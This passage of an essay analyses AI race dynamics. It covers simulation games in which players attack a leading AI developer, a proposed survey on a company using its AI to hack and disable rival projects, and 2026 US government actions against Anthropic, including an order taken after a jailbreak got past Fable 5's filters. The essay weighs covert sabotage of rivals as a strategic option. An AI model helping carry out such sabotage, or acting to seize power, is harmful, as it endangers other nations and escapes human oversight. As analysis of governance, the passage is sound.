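Bryson Gillette's survey came closest to asking about one actor in control. Of the adults surveyed, 65% thought that concentrating power in whoever created superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said the same about potential human extinction. A company that disabled all its rivals would be asking the public to accept more of the first danger in return for less of the second, but respondents didn't have to choose between them. The survey also included only Americans, so it can't show whether people in other countries would accept an American intervention.

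### Playing out an AI race

Unlike survey respondents, players in a simulation game have to deal with how the other side responds to their decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which three of the team ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

The players form four teams. Two play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team can invent and take two policy actions and decide which AI research to fund, and it can keep its choices secret. The facilitator works out the results, partly from scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, which would transform society as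 much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll helps determine whether the AI is safe.

Players rarely cooperated for long. They agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together in only a few games. When they had a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources was not. In almost all games, the facilitator also asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about those concerns before the game.

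In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked the leader. China and Tencent, for example, might discover that Alphabet was close to success and launch a cyber operation to halt its work or steal it. At most one government approves such an attack. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the players a reason to deploy AI in a hurry. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement beforehand that each state will keep its independence, whoever gets the AI first.

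These attacks support Christiano's view that states would see overwhelming force as a threat to their existence. But they also weaken part of Critch's argument, because rivals feared the leader simply for being about to win, even though it had not necessarily planned to attack anyone. If leading the race frightens rivals that much, a laboratory may not reassure them by renouncing pivotal acts, and planning such acts may add less to their fear than Critch expects. The broken agreements also give some support to Yudkowsky's doubts about institutions.

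The weight these results deserve depends on who ran and played the games. The facilitators helped design the game, decided what each action led to and then wrote the paper. If they believed that war makes AI less safe, they would tend to rule that it did, so the bad endings partly reflect their own opinions. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. Players from Europe and the United States were also less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments.

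The facilitators describe frequencies in words, not counts, and they filled in a form recording what happened after only 17 of the 43 games. So nobody can calculate how often an attack followed a broken agreement, or whether attacks were rarer when a treaty existed. The games are better evidence that well-informed people can persuade themselves to launch a preventive attack than of how likely governments are to launch one.

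Researchers could learn more by randomly choosing half the games to include an international body with the power to approve interventions. They would need many games, because with 20 of each kind they could reliably detect only a very large change, such as a fall from about 70% to 26% in the share of games with an attack.

### An experiment on the question itself

A survey experiment could test the effect of authorization more cheaply. Every respondent would read about an American company that uses its AI to shut down all rival AI projects by breaking into their computers, and the researchers would vary the other details at random.

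| Detail | Versions | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | Nobody outside the company; the American government; a coalition without the respondent's country; the Security Council | How broad a mandate must be to reduce backlash |
| How soon the company acted | Three weeks or six months after finding the danger | Whether people forgive haste |
| What happened | All rivals stopped for a year; half were working again within a month | Whether success makes up for a missing mandate |
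| Expert opinion | Scientists from several countries judged the plan sound; no mention of scientists | Whether approval matters only as a sign of wisdom |

The story has 32 versions. Approval in three weeks is fast for the Security Council but believable, since it passed Resolution 1373 in 17 days. The story has to state the timing. Otherwise, respondents would assume that Council approval took longer, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of permission from the effect of delay.

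The researchers should ask respondents whether they approve and, more importantly, whether their government ought to retaliate, speed up its own AI projects, share safety research with the company or let inspectors in. They should also measure the anticipation effect by giving a separate group a story in which the company is only preparing. In half of those stories the company has promised to ask for permission, and in the other half it has refused to promise. If Critch is right, the refusal should make people more eager to speed up their own country's projects before any attack has happened.

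The survey should cover countries that would have different reasons to object, such as the United States, China, India, France and Brazil. If about half the respondents favour retaliation, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people for each kind of approval, or about 6,300 in each country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two kinds. To detect a nine-point difference, the size of the largest effect that Chapman and Reiter found, they would need about 1,900 people per country.

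Officials are harder to recruit. With 200 in a country, split evenly between two versions, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of 20 points or more. They could detect smaller differences by showing each official several versions, a common way to study how people trade one consideration against another. If each official judged six versions, and the answers were independent, a difference of about eight points would be detectable. *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* describes a study that combined this method with longer stories in a survey of 3,000 Americans. In China the researchers might have to settle for retired officials and government advisers, who could be franker than serving officials but might also be less cautious.

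The results could replace some guesses in the argument about waiting. The earlier calculation assumed that permission cut the risk of acting from 20% to 5%, partly by preventing backlash. If Chinese respondents wanted to retaliate just as much when the American government had approved the attack, that assumed reduction would be too large for permission from Washington. If the attack's success reduced the desire to retaliate far more than any approval did, the case for acting alone would be stronger than it is now.

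The answers would still be hypothetical. The survey could exaggerate backlash, because respondents risk nothing by ticking "retaliate", while a minister who orders retaliation might start a war. It could also understate backlash, because respondents would know that no foreign company had actually broken into their country's computers. Researchers could partly check for both errors by interviewing the same people again after a real incident, such as an AI company's model entering somebody else's systems without permission, and comparing what they wanted their governments to do with what they had predicted they would want.

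## How governments reacted to AI companies' own decisions in 2026

As far as anyone has reported, no AI company attacked a rival's projects in 2026, so no government has yet had to respond to a pivotal act. The closest evidence comes from decisions Anthropic made about its own models that American officials thought a company shouldn't make alone. In March the government blacklisted Anthropic, and in April it tried to limit who could use the company's best hacking model. In June it issued an order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline.

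### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It would not let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* reports that in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 pm that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon might use a Korean War-era production law to compel the company to comply, or label it a "supply-chain risk", a term officials usually reserve for companies tied to hostile foreign governments.

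Amodei refused. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in letters dated 3 March, the first time an American company had received that label, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Contractors could no longer use Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon.

The government had made its designations under two different laws, and the courts split. A California judge blocked one designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the California court saw unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington accepted the government's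 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Washington ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals ruling fits Christiano's prediction that states would respond strongly to a developer with overwhelming power. Anthropic had only refused two uses of its product. Even so, the government argued that an army relying on an AI model has to worry about what the model's maker could do, and two judges accepted this. A company able to disable every rival would give governments far more to worry about.

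But Google, OpenAI and xAI can presumably alter their models too. They reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon kept buying from them. Anthropic therefore seems to have been labeled more for refusing the terms than for being able to alter its models. Lawfare granted that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, raised some real concerns about relying on the company as a supplier, but found that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

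Politics also played a part. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people about AI to get regulations that suited it. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Hegseth telling Congress that Amodei was "an ideological lunatic" who shouldn't have "sole decision-making over what we do". Hegseth insulted Amodei and objected to private control in the same sentence, so it is hard to tell how the Pentagon would have treated a company it liked.

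### Who could use Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability Yudkowsky cited that month, and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations got access. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

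Anthropic had been discussing its Mythos model with American officials, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped the company if it had chosen a general release. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Six weeks earlier, the administration had declared the company a security risk. Telling officials about the model had helped Anthropic get a hearing, but they also wanted wider government access to Mythos, which only Anthropic could supply.

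At the end of April, the White House objected when Anthropic proposed to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials were worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many customers and the government too. Anthropic replied that it did.

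The White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though this would have worsened its relationship with the government. Anthropic kept negotiating instead. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. That was more than Anthropic had asked for in April.

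Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. News reports suggested it was SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when officials asked. But the additions damaged trust, and the National Security Agency soon pushed for emergency export controls.

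This is the year's clearest example of backlash against a company that went beyond its permission. Officials responded to the April plan with a request and to the June additions with a threat of legal controls. But they might have reacted just as strongly to a suspected Chinese connection on the approved list, so the missing permission may not explain the difference.

Waiting for approval also kept organizations from using Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Glasswing partners, who already had access, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If so, a month's delay used up between a twelfth and a sixth of the time defenders had to prepare. But each new user increased the risk that the model would leak, and unauthorized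 people had reportedly gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement.

### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block help with hacking. Both were offline by the night of 12 June.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

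A source at Anthropic said that at 1 pm on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

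The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that American and British officials helped test the safeguards before the launch.

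Anthropic's later tests suggest the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including an earlier version of China's Kimi, could find the same flaws Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, though it was unclear how they had learned of it.

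The order's legal basis was doubtful. American law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it needs a licence to export something. But the regulation that the letter cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It also treated using a model as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is hard to justify. Somebody who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Export rules also don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. That weakens a reply the government could make, that people can use many such answers to train a copy of the model.

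Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and expressly rejected mandatory licensing.

### How access returned

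Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the department let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. It promised to give the government early access to important new models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The department set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

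| Decision by officials | Counting from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 111 more users of Mythos Preview | The White House's objection | At most about five weeks |
| Restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's warning | About a day |
| Let American organizations use Mythos 5 again | The June order | 14 days |
| Lift all the controls | The June order | 18 days |

The government restricted the models faster than any plausible rival could have caught up. Its approvals took longer, but all of them came within the few months' lead that a top developer might have. This mildly supports the view that the laboratory with the sabotage plan should wait for authorization. However, Anthropic was only asking to supply a product, and permission to wreck foreign companies' computers would be much harder to get.

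The June order is weaker evidence that the government could stop such a laboratory. Anthropic was easy to stop because it obeyed the order. Officials also learned of the jailbreak because Amazon could test a product on sale, and outsiders could not test a system that a laboratory kept to itself. The order left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models, so a team of Americans planning an attack could lawfully have kept using them.

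Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to go public and investors might not like a government that could switch off its products at will. Such reasons would matter less to a team convinced that a rival was about to destroy the world.

The episode also weakens the case for authorization as a safety check. The earlier calculation assumed that permission makes acting much safer, partly because outsiders would find faults in the plan. By Anthropic's account, the government at first raised no objection to Fable 5, then forced it offline three days after launch over something that, according to Anthropic's tests, weaker models could also do. If those tests are right, the check caught very little. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar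 with the administration's thinking as saying of the two sides that "they just speak in different languages". If approval depends on how well an applicant gets on with officials, they could approve a dangerous plan from a well-connected company and reject a safer plan from another.

The American government's approval did not reassure politicians in allied countries. An executive order is a kind of authorization, but to people in Paris it still looked like a decision someone else had made for them. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Others in Europe called for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power that their own countries control. If these calls lead to more competing AI projects, the race could become less safe, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita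 and colleagues.

### Did the controls slow the wrong company?

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe thought the June order raised the risk. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, warned officials about it, and put filters on Fable 5 so strict that customers complained. It then lost the use of its best models while its competitors kept theirs. People who hope a careful company will use its lead to slow down and work on safety would count that as lost time.

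The direct loss was probably small. If the new model made Anthropic's research one and a half times as fast, and nobody at the company could use it during the 14 days before the exemption for foreign employees, Anthropic would have lost about five days of progress. If the model made research four times as fast, the loss would have been ten to eleven days. Both figures are too high if American employees kept using the model. Only a much longer ban, or repeated bans, would eliminate a lead of several months.

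It also matters whether Anthropic would have spent the time on safety. In February, on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models without proven safety measures. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, suggested that keeping the promise had come to feel like disarming alone. Platformer also reported this, though its author, who is engaged to an Anthropic employee, otherwise defended the company. A company may be more careful than its rivals and still not plan to stop training more capable models while they continue.

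The order could do lasting harm by changing what other developers disclose. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as threats because none matched Mythos's ability. Anthropic had publicized that ability when it explained why Mythos was dangerous. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. A company that expects to lose a product if it gives a warning might keep quiet about the next dangerous ability it finds.

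On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI showed the government its new model, GPT-5.6, and at the government's request released it first to a small group of partners. This was the first sign that developers might still cooperate, but OpenAI may have done so because it had just watched what happened to Anthropic. Officials can see whether a developer hands over a model for testing, so fear can make it do that without making it volunteer what its own staff have found.

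Supporters of stronger controls replied that the choice shouldn't have been Anthropic's. Just Security's April essay called the company's handling of Mythos reasonable but objected that safety had depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The unilateralist's curse applies here, because the next company to build such a model might release it to everyone or publish its weights, after which nobody could take it back.

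That reply supports having rules, and the June order barely counted as one. Transformer argued that companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy such abilities, but it also criticized the White House for intervening without a law or clear thresholds. Anthropic took a similar position on the night it shut down the models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

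Just Security proposed letting a regulator test a model before its release and pause the release if the model crossed limits set in advance by law. This would be a form of prior authorization, and it would spare companies a 90-minute ultimatum over an undefined danger. But the regulator would get involved only when a developer wanted to make a model widely available, so a laboratory planning to use its system secretly against its rivals would never apply for authorization.

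### Telling the government first

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the two companies said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government before they told the public. They didn't name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat.

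Officials acted on the information before the announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, which the discoveries don't affect. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), by the news site The Record, reports that the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Nobody issued a public ultimatum or announced controls on the companies' models.

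Early disclosure doesn't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic had also told officials about Fable 5 before its launch, and that didn't protect it. But Fable 5 was already on sale to the public, so the government had something to stop, whereas in December the companies were keeping both the models and the methods to themselves. Officials also needed the companies' help in December to repair government networks, and two rivals had made the same discovery, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as one disliked company's publicity. Any of these differences could explain the calmer response, and the government may have made demands in private.

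If a laboratory told officials it could disable every rival, the government might want the laboratory's system for itself, whereas in December it could fix its encryption without taking anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. Other governments would also have to decide how to interpret the laboratory's disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the American government first, and it had told the British government. Chinese officials, for whom no briefing has been reported, learned from a public statement that two American companies could weaken some of the world's encryption and that the American government had known before they did.
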